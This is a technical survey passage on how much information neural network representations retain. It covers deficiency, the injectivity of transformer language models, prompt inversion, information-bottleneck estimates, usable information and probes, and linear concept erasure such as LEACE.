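A more recent paper, Akdemir's *Le Cam Distortion* (2025), considers models that learn from clean data ("source") but must work on degraded data ("target"). A common remedy is to train the model until its representations of the two look alike. Akdemir argues that this can destroy information found only in the clean data. Since one can add noise but not remove it, he proposes learning a garbling that turns clean data into imitation target data and training on the result.

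He tested this on CIFAR-10 with blurred and noisy pictures as the target. The rival, CycleGAN, learns to translate pictures in both directions.

| Method | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on degraded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training only | 81.0% | 17.5% |
| CycleGAN | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Learned garbling | 81.2% | 26.5% |

The learned garbling preserved accuracy on clean pictures, but CycleGAN did better on degraded ones, which are the reason for adapting the model. Anyone who can store two models could keep the original for clean pictures. Akdemir attributes the gap to degradations that his simulator left out, such as JPEG compression, although he mentions only blur and noise when describing the test pictures.

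In a simple control task, an agent had to steer a number towards zero using noisy observations. The learned garbling scored −25.3, where higher is better, compared with −48.6 for clean training and −1290.2 for an agent forced to use matching representations, which learned to ignore its observations. In preliminary runs with a simulated hopping robot, the learned garbling scored lowest, at 37, compared with 157 for matching representations and about 959 for clean training. In a test with 20-dimensional data, matching representations had less than half the error of the learned garbling on noisy inputs (1.94 against 5.17) and almost the same error on clean ones (1.40 against 1.36). Matching representations therefore do harm in some settings, but not in all of them.

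One of the paper's theorems uses deficiency in the opposite direction from the paper's own definition. An appendix also derives a deficiency of at least 8.49, although deficiency is measured in total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1.

### Why deficiency is hard to measure in a network

None of these experiments computed a deficiency. Akdemir used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of certain smooth functions under two distributions. In one of his checks, two distributions had the same mean and variance but different shapes. Their total variation distance was about 0.40, but their maximum mean discrepancy was close to zero.

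Deficiency requires a match for each value of Y separately, so a researcher needs labelled examples of both channels. Matching only the overall distributions is not enough, even with a perfect measure of distance. Suppose the source and target both transmit a fair bit Y without error. A garbling that always flips the bit still outputs half 0s and half 1s, so it reproduces the target's overall distribution exactly, but it is wrong for every value of Y.

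This is much harder in high dimensions. Two samples of a continuous quantity almost never share a value, so the total variation distance between the raw samples is 1 even when they come from the same distribution. One could sort the states into bins, but recording only the sign of each number in a state of 1,000 numbers already gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible bins, and the linear program has a row of unknowns for each bin.

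A classifier trained to distinguish the imitation from the real representation avoids the need for bins. Its success gives a lower bound on how much the two differ, but they could still be far apart if it fails, because a better classifier might succeed. By the randomization theorem, the gap on any one task is also a lower bound on the deficiency, but calculating it requires knowing how well the best possible rule for the weaker representation performs. A trained probe gives only a lower bound on that performance. One can calculate the best rule by hand for the coin channels, but it is usually unknown for the activations of a large network.

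## Do language models discard information about their prompts, and how can the loss be measured?

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different states. Researchers had often assumed the opposite, because several components of a transformer merge vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's mean, so two vectors that differ by the same amount in every coordinate give the same output. But a component that merges many points of a continuous space can still give different outputs for the finitely many points that prompts occupy.

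### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the last layer's state at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. It has four conditions.

- The model has a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, a width of at least 4, and at least one attention head in each block (an attention step followed by an MLP).
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. GELU and SiLU, the usual activation functions in current models, qualify. ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero.
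- The initial weights come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, with probability one over the initial weights, no two prompts share a state after training. Collisions remain possible for special weights, such as those that give two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input).

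To prove this, fix two prompts s and t and treat the weights θ as the variable. Let

D(θ) = ‖h_θ(s) − h_θ(t)‖²

be the squared distance between their states. D is real-analytic because it combines real-analytic components. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, much as a polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts.

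If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, set all the weights inside the blocks to zero. Each block then passes its input through unchanged, and the final state is the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, which one can choose to be different for s and t. If the prompts differ only at an earlier position, one attention head in the first block can attend almost entirely to that position and copy a signal from it. (As printed, the construction fails when t's token at that position is the same as the shared last token, but swapping the roles of s and t repairs it.)

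There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same representation still has volume zero. Initial weights drawn from a density therefore fall outside this set with probability one.

Training could undo this only by moving a region of positive volume into the collision set. A gradient step changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. The determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near θ. When all weights are zero, this determinant equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the width and w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the target. The length of w is below 1, so the determinant is positive there. Because the determinant is also real-analytic, it can be zero only on a set of volume zero. Everywhere else the step is locally reversible, so it can move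 only a volume-zero set of weights into the collision set. The same argument applies to each later step.

### Where the theorem applies

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last-position state of each layer. At a given layer, either some pair of different prompts has the same state whatever the weights are, or almost all choices of weights give every pair different states. Before the first block, prompts with the same length and last token always have the same state. From the first block onwards, the weights used in the proof give every pair different states.

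The proof also relies on each position having its own trainable vector, as in GPT-2. Llama and many other current models instead encode relative positions, which affect only how much attention each token receives. In such a model, prompts that repeat one token a different number of times, such as "a" and "a a", have the same last-position state whatever the weights. Every position starts with the same vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the positions stay identical through every layer. A special token at the start of every text prevents this by making the first vector different.

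Real training also differs from the gradient descent that the theorem assumes. Von Strauss argues that smooth optimisers such as Adam also preserve injectivity, but that the proof does not cover clipping, hard limits on weights or low-precision updates.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the prediction on 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two general collections of text and a collection of Python code. They compared about 5 billion pairs of last-position states, counting a pair as a collision if the two states were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance between any two states.

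| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the closest pairs were almost identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only by a few blank lines at the end. The team also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma-3-1B, this meant comparing 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

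The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from the states at every position of one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. Since the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials. SipIt uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds.

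SipIt does not show how much a single state retains about earlier tokens. It would work even on a model with attention switched off, because the state at each position would still identify that position's token. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, wrongly describes SipIt as working from a single state.

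Under the theorem, each block of the partition contains exactly one prompt, so the conditional entropy H(X | h(X)) is zero at every layer. The partition is therefore the same for two models of very different quality, and for an early and a late layer of one model. A definition of knowledge based only on blocks counts everything the prompt determines as known in all of these cases.

### How many prompts fit into one state?

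The theorem treats states as lists of real numbers, but a computer stores each number with finitely many bits. A state with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. At lengths beyond about 4,200 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a last-position state.

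Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general formula, in which the number of tokens is at most

(coordinates × bits per coordinate) / log₂(vocabulary size).

The paper uses this count to bound how much text a model can generate from one input vector, but the same count applies to storing a prompt in one state.

Most strings of 4,200 random tokens are gibberish, and natural text needs fewer bits per token. At an assumed 4 bits per token, the counting argument would force typical texts to collide in the final state only beyond about 16,000 tokens. It does not force collisions in the full array of columns, because each new token adds another 65,536-bit column. If two prompts collide only in the final state, the model must make the same next-token prediction for both, but its later predictions can still differ because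 attention also uses the earlier columns.

The limit is lower if states must also be at least some distance ε apart. A ball of radius r in d dimensions can contain at most (1 + 2r/ε)^d such states. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a bound of this form to show that a model can produce only a limited number of sequences from prompts of a given length. With r = 10ε, a state with 4,096 coordinates can encode at most about 18,000 bits about the prompt, or about 1,150 tokens.

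Some prompts become almost indistinguishable much sooner. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence after its last token was repeated once. They proved that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. They also asked Gemma 7B to count the digits in a row of 1s. Once the row had about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the last layer's state by close to the smallest difference the machine could represent. The effect appeared later when the digits varied, and in a similar copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

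Averaging explains part of this. If attention scores lie between −M and M, a column that attends to j tokens gives each of them a weight of at most e^(2M)/j, so the maximum weight of a single token shrinks as the text grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) uses a similar bound to derive a limit on how much changing one token can affect the final state.

Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. When the row reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". Its answers improved considerably when the prompt included a hint to check carefully, so at least some of the information was still available in the earlier columns.

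These results are compatible with the collision search. The theorem guarantees that distances are greater than zero, but not by how much, and 100,000 ordinary texts are unlikely to include two long rows of ones that differ by a single digit.

### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding changes the model slightly, but the rounded model still computes its states at higher precision.

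Von Strauss rounded the states themselves, using up to 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct he found no collisions at 8 bits per coordinate and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The collisions probably result from how he spaced the 16 levels in each layer. He based the spacing on the largest coordinate of any state, so a few extreme values can make the steps so wide that most coordinates round to the same few levels. There were enough possible values to keep the states distinct, since 4,096 coordinates of 4 bits allow 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ states. He notes that a more careful choice of scale could reduce the distortion.

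### What the information bottleneck experiments measured

An earlier dispute about compression in neural networks involved the same difficulty. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that networks learn in two phases, with the hidden state T first gaining information about the label Y and then losing information about the input X that is not needed to predict Y. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017, after plotting I(X; T) against I(T; Y) during training. They suggested that the second phase, compression, helps networks generalise to new data.

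Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe the two main replies. Saxe and colleagues (2018) argued that the choice of activation function can produce the compression phase. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) argued that networks do not need to compress to generalise.

In a deterministic network, the exact mutual information I(X; T) usually cannot show compression. If N equally likely inputs all produce different states, it stays at log₂ N bits. For continuous inputs it is usually infinite, because the input determines every binary digit of the state, and each further digit adds about one bit per coordinate, without limit.

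Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's output into bins before calculating the information about the input. Since the input determines which bin each output falls into, the result equals the entropy of the binned state, which depends on how widely the states are spread relative to the bin width. For example, suppose a neuron with weight w receives an input x of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. It computes tanh(wx), which stays between −1 and 1, and four bins of width 0.5 cover that range.

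| Weight w | Outputs | Bins in use | Binned estimate | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.05, ±0.15 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | ±0.96, ±1.00 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, the estimate rises and then falls, although the neuron never merges two inputs. It falls because large weights push the outputs towards −1 and 1, where they share bins. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading out, and with bins of the same width its estimate rises from 0 to 1.5 bits and stays there. Binned estimates therefore measured how tightly states clustered at a chosen scale. Clustering may matter for learning, but it is not a loss of information about the input.

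Conklin and colleagues revived the approach for language models with softer bins. They scale each state to length 1, compare it with a set of random directions, and turn the similarities into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling, their estimate equals the mutual information between the input label and a direction drawn with those probabilities. The draw depends on the input only through the state, so the estimate cannot exceed the information the state carries about the label.

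As the language model OLMo2 7B trained, the estimated information its representations held about the input first rose and then slowly fell. Smaller models compressed the input poorly late in training. Across six families of models, the ratio of information about the following text to information about the input correlated with benchmark scores.

These findings are compatible with injectivity because the "input" in most of the results is only the current token. The team could not estimate probabilities for whole prompts, since few long contexts occur more than once. Using only the current token also weakens their claim that the models approach an optimal limit. They place this limit where the state carries as much information about the following text as about the input. That is a true limit only if the state depends on the following text solely through the labelled input. But the state also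 carries information about earlier tokens, which can help to predict what follows, so it could in principle carry more information about the following text than about the input.

### Measures that depend on a scale

If almost no two prompts produce exactly the same hidden state, a measure of information loss has to ignore some differences between states as too small or too hard to use. Researchers decide which differences to ignore in several ways.

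| Measure | What counts as discarded | Choices that set the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separation margin | a difference between prompts that hardly moves the state | the distance, its units and the prompts compared |
| Added noise | a difference that noise hides | the size and direction of the noise |
| Tolerance | changes to the input that leave the state nearly the same | the tolerance and the changes allowed |
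| Discretised code | a difference that does not alter the code | the bins or the trained encoder |
| Fisher information | a small movement of the state that barely affects predictions | what is predicted, and for which inputs |
| Reconstruction error | whatever a decoder gets wrong | the decoder and the score for errors |

A margin is the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a set. Von Strauss proves that moving every state by less than half the margin cannot make two of them collide, while a larger movement can. But distances depend on units. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the collision search grew from 0.001 to 0.620 with depth. The states themselves also get longer with depth, and when von Strauss divided distances by the average length, the margins stayed roughly level across layers. (He used the first percentile of the distances to each state's nearest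 neighbour instead of the true minimum, so his figures describe hard cases but don't guarantee that no pair is closer.)

Von Strauss also divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which their prompts differ. The lowest ratio fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, which he takes as a sign that long prompts are harder to separate. The method may explain much of this fall. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so if the states stay equally far apart, doubling the texts' length nearly doubles the number of differing tokens and nearly halves the ratio.

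Adding random noise makes the state a noisy channel, for which mutual information is finite and can fall. The two closest states in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B are 0.620 apart. If their prompts are equally likely and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate, the best guess about which prompt produced a state is wrong 0.1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, it is wrong 38% of the time. Multiplying all states by ten before adding the stronger noise would bring the error back to 0.1% without changing the partition.

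How well noise hides a prompt also depends on the noise's direction and on what an attacker knows about it. Bell added noise to states of Mistral-7B to stop an attacker from finding the matching prompt in a list. When the noise was concentrated in 128 chosen directions, an attacker who picked the nearest state found the right prompt only 7% of the time. Other noise that damaged the model's predictions just as much left the success rate at 93% to 95%. But an attacker who knew the 128 directions and gave them little weight succeeded every time. Bell tested 1,536 noise designs of this general kind, and none gave both moderate protection and moderately good predictions.

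One can also look for changes to the input that a state hardly registers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, proposed entropy-based measures of how much input information each layer discards. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) gives a formula for images. It adds independent Gaussian noise to the pixels and asks how much noise they can take while the squared distance between the new state and the original stays below a tolerance τ. If pixel i can take noise with standard deviation σᵢ, its discarded information is

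Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe).

Suppose the state is the single number 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, and the tolerance τ limits its average squared movement, 9σ₁² + 0.01σ₂². The total entropy is highest when each pixel uses half of the tolerance, which makes σ₂ 30 times σ₁. The measure then counts about 4.9 more bits as discarded for x₂ than for x₁. Quadrupling τ adds one bit to both values but doesn't change the difference between them, so the difference means more than either value alone.

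Because the noise is added to each input independently, the formula misses changes that cancel each other out. In this example, raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 30 leaves the state unchanged. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) extends the measure to text by adding noise to word embeddings. Most of the resulting vectors do not correspond to any word, so the measure describes how the network responds to inputs that no text can produce.

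In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to encode each hidden state as a string of 0s and 1s from which it could approximately rebuild the state, and they penalised high entropy in the codes. They applied it to Llama 3.2-1B on 262,144 texts, at positions from the first token to the 1,024th. At each layer, the entropy of the codes rose with the length of the text and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off at longer lengths.

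Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. The codes support only the narrower conclusion that states stop becoming more varied at the resolution of the code. The method also adds up the entropies of individual bits, which overestimates the total unless the bits are independent. In another test, they gave the model film reviews to classify, preceded by worked examples. Adding examples made the prompts longer but lowered the entropy, and they interpret this as the model removing information that the task does not need. The exact states almost surely still differ, so the examples made them more alike without erasing information about the reviews.

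Fisher information measures how sensitive predictions are to small movements of the state. For a state h and a next token y drawn from the model's own predictions p(y | h), it is the matrix

F = E[∇ log p(y | h) ∇ log p(y | h)ᵀ],

where the gradients are with respect to h. Moving the state by a small amount δ changes the predictions by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). A direction has low Fisher information if moving along it barely changes the predictions, even if it separates many prompts.

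Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the log-odds between them are 3h₁ + 0.1h₂. At even odds, moving h₁ by 0.1 changes the predictions by about 0.011 nats, and moving h₂ by the same amount has an effect 900 times smaller. When the model is 99% sure of one token, both effects are about 25 times smaller than at even odds. Low Fisher information can therefore result from the model's confidence even when the state doesn't lack information.

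The measure is also unreliable for large changes. Bell estimated the 128 most sensitive directions in the middle layer of several models. Deleting them from Mistral-7B's state changed its predictions by only 0.06 nats, while keeping only those directions changed the predictions of Mistral-7B and two larger models by 5 to 10 nats. One reason may be that 128 directions are just 3% of the 4,096 in Mistral-7B's state. For the larger models, Bell also estimated the directions from only 200 examples, and different halves of the examples gave different directions. In the GPT-2 family, by contrast, deleting the sensitive directions changed the predictions more than keeping only those directions did.

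The remaining approach is to train a decoder to recover the input from the hidden state. If the decoder assigns probabilities to prompts, its average log loss is at least H(X | h(X)), so this average is an upper bound on the information about the prompt that the state has lost. For a language model, this conditional entropy is almost surely zero, so any log loss comes from the decoder.

Kuratov and colleagues used a language model with fixed weights as the decoder. For each text, they searched for one input vector that would make the model reproduce it. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens from a book at 99% accuracy, and for up to 792 tokens of random words. The vector lowered the model's total log loss by similar amounts for the book text (4,866) and the random words (4,541). The model could reproduce more tokens from the book because it can predict much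 of that text without the vector.

The counting formula implies that a vector of this size could hold about 3,860 tokens from Llama's larger vocabulary, nearly five times the figure for random words. The experiment shows what a model can decode from a vector chosen for the purpose, not what its own states retain from a prompt. Width alone does not determine the result, since Pythia-2.8B reconstructed only 128 tokens and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reconstructed 512. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up that adds tokens one at a time until exact reconstruction fails, also finds that the fixed decoding model limits capacity. The definition of usable information includes this dependence on the decoder.

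## What can a reader of limited power extract from a representation?

Suppose someone encrypts a collection of messages with the same key. Different messages still have different ciphertexts, so the partition stays the same, and a ciphertext carries as much mutual information about any question as the original message did. Yet a person without the key learns practically nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could break the cipher. This assumption also makes mutual information useless for comparing the states of a transformer language model, because each state almost surely identifies its prompt and so carries all of the prompt's information.

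### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a family V of prediction rules. A rule f turns a state r into probabilities f[r] for the values of Y, and it has a default forecast f[∅] for when it sees nothing. The lowest average log losses that the family can achieve with and without the state are

H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](Y)] and H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)],

where "inf" is the lowest value that rules in V reach or approach. The usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the difference:

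I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

The definition also requires that a reader can always ignore the state. If some rule in V can produce a forecast, V must also contain a rule that gives that same forecast whatever the state. This guarantees that usable information is never negative.

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. A larger family lowers both entropies, so their difference, the usable information, does not necessarily rise. But if the smaller family can already express the overall frequencies of the labels, H_V(Y) equals H(Y) for both families. Usable information then grows with the family and never exceeds the mutual information. Up to a scaling factor, the R² of linear regression (the share of variance explained) is also usable information, with V consisting of linear rules that predict a number with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise.

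### The XOR of two bits

In the three-bit example, h1 = (a, b, c) and h2 = (a, b XOR c). The reader is a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of Y = 1 as a weighted sum of the state's coordinates plus a constant.

Suppose Y = b XOR c and the reader sees h1. Y is 0 when (b, c) is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and 1 when it is (0, 1) or (1, 0). Whether Y is 0 or 1, b, c and a each average 1/2, so the average log-odds is the same for both values of Y, whatever the weights. Log loss is a convex function of the log-odds, so varying the log-odds around their average can't reduce the average loss for either value. The best rule therefore gives even odds every time and loses 1 bit, the same as without seeing h1, so the usable information is 0 bits.

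A reader that sees h2 can put a weight w on the second coordinate and add the constant −w/2, which gives log-odds of w/2 in favour of the right answer. The loss is log₂(1 + e^(−w/2)), about 0.01 bits when w is 10. It approaches zero as w grows, so the usable information is 1 bit.

| Target | Mutual information with h1 | Linearly usable from h1 | Mutual information with h2 | Linearly usable from h2 |
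|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b XOR c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Computing h2 from h1 merges inputs and loses b, but it lets a linear reader extract b XOR c. Xu and colleagues describe such gains as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes this description because processing only makes existing information more usable. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and it still holds here.

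A linear rule can do better than guessing even when there are zero usable bits. The rule "answer 0 if b + c exceeds 1.5, and otherwise 1" is right for three of the four pairs. But a linear reader that has to state probabilities can't improve its score this way, because the penalty for being confidently wrong on the fourth pair outweighs the gain on the other three.

### Single examples

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for a single pair (x, y):

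PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′ is the best rule in V with the input and g is the best rule without it. Averaged over all pairs, this gives the usable information. For example, the bit a agrees with the fact y nine times in ten. A reader who sees a should give 0.9 to the matching value, compared with 0.5 beforehand. The pointwise value is 0.85 bits when a is right and −2.32 bits when it is wrong, and the average is the 0.53 bits that a carries about y.

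To estimate these values, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model twice, once on the real inputs and once on empty ones, and compared the two models on held-out data. Some of the examples with the lowest values were mislabeled. Usable information also revealed overfitting early. It was at its lowest after ten passes through the training data, when accuracy had barely declined. This happens because models assign less probability to right answers well before they start giving wrong ones.

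### How powerful should a probe be?

A probe estimates the information usable by its own family of predictors. Its held-out log loss is on average at least H_V(Y | R), so poor training makes the estimate too low. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the family, if log-probabilities stay between −B and B. This guarantee can be loose. With B = 5, 10,000 examples and 90% confidence, the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the family alone allows an error of about 0.24 nats, or 0.35 bits.

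Before this definition was available, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows that a state encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned it. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

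| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising words, although low selectivity does not prove that it did.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound, so the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and finding the information. They also assumed that the language model BERT never gives two sentences the same embeddings, and concluded that its embeddings contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.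 They therefore doubted whether probing for such information was worthwhile, and called for a formal definition of how easily a reader can extract it. Usable information is one such definition.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the length of a message to measure how easily a probe can learn a property from a state. Alice has the states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice must send him the labels. In their online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the state makes the property easy to learn, the probe predicts well after few examples and the message is short.

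A two-layer version of Hewitt and Liang's large MLP, tested on ELMo's first layer, predicted parts of speech with 97.5% accuracy and random labels with 91.9%. The message lengths differed far more, at 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for random labels, compared with about 5,100 without compression. An alternative code, which includes the probe's weights in the message, gave similar results (85 and 470 kilobits).

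Researchers still use control tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's chain of reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position in the chain. All 50 probes beat it, with an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

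### Floors and ceilings

A control task shows how much a probe can memorise, but not how well simple features of the input would predict the real target. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe score with two reference points. For a target T, the floor is the best R² that a chosen set of simple inputs O allows, and the ceiling is the best that the full input I allows:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)]/Var(T), ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)]/Var(T).

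The headroom is the gap between the floor and the ceiling, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers, (R² − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned meta-analysis, which pools several studies' estimates of one effect. The estimates vary because each has sampling error, with a known variance σᵢ², and because the true effect differs between studies, with a hidden variance τ². The ideal weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the model has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The floor used only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also used the estimates. Garg then changed the data so that sampling error caused most of the variation between estimates.

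| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The raw score and its ceiling both fell by more than a third. Garg concludes that the data had become less informative and that the representation had not deteriorated. However, the model's answers got worse. Its error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator given τ² on the original data, but more than twice the ideal estimator's error on the changed data. This may be partly because τ² was harder to infer, but the normalised score cannot show whether the model still used the information in its state.

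Garg also calculated floors for published probes of language models from the input text alone and set most of the ceilings to 1. For world locations, short strings of letters from the place names gave an R² of 0.61. The published probes recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom above that floor, so Llama-2's states seemed to encode where places are. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they showed little beyond what the names gave. Probes for a user's age, gender, education or social status were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 92% to 98%. For truth probes, the result depended on the dataset.

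The floor depends on which inputs count as simple, so Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe scores. A share below 100% may be due to the probe rather than to information missing from the state.

### Removing a concept

A state guards a concept Z against a family V if no rule in V predicts Z from the state better than a constant forecast. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) bases this definition on usable information, which is zero for a guarded concept.

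*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a state guards Z against every linear rule, under every convex loss, if and only if the average state is the same for each value of Z. The XOR argument above shows that if the averages are equal, no linear rule can beat the best constant forecast. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant forecast lowers its log loss.

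Their method, also called LEACE, produces this condition with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared change, among maps that multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant. With μ the average state, it is

x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

W rescales the centred states so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the directions that correlate with Z, of which there is at most one if Z has two values. W⁺ then undoes the rescaling, and the method subtracts the result from x.

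Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's states for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, fitting the erasers in order from the first layer because each erasure changes the states that later layers produce. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model therefore seems to depend heavily on information that a linear reader can use.

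LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers. In h1, the averages are the same for both values of b XOR c, so LEACE changes nothing, but a reader that can multiply coordinates can compute the bit exactly as b + c − 2bc. Even a classifier that takes a linear classifier's probabilities as input can sometimes recover an erased concept, because the two combined are no longer linear.

The guarantee also does not cover every way of scoring a linear rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC can still be better than chance when the class averages are equal. For example, suppose a state is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but two-thirds of the time a state from the second class is lower than one from the first.

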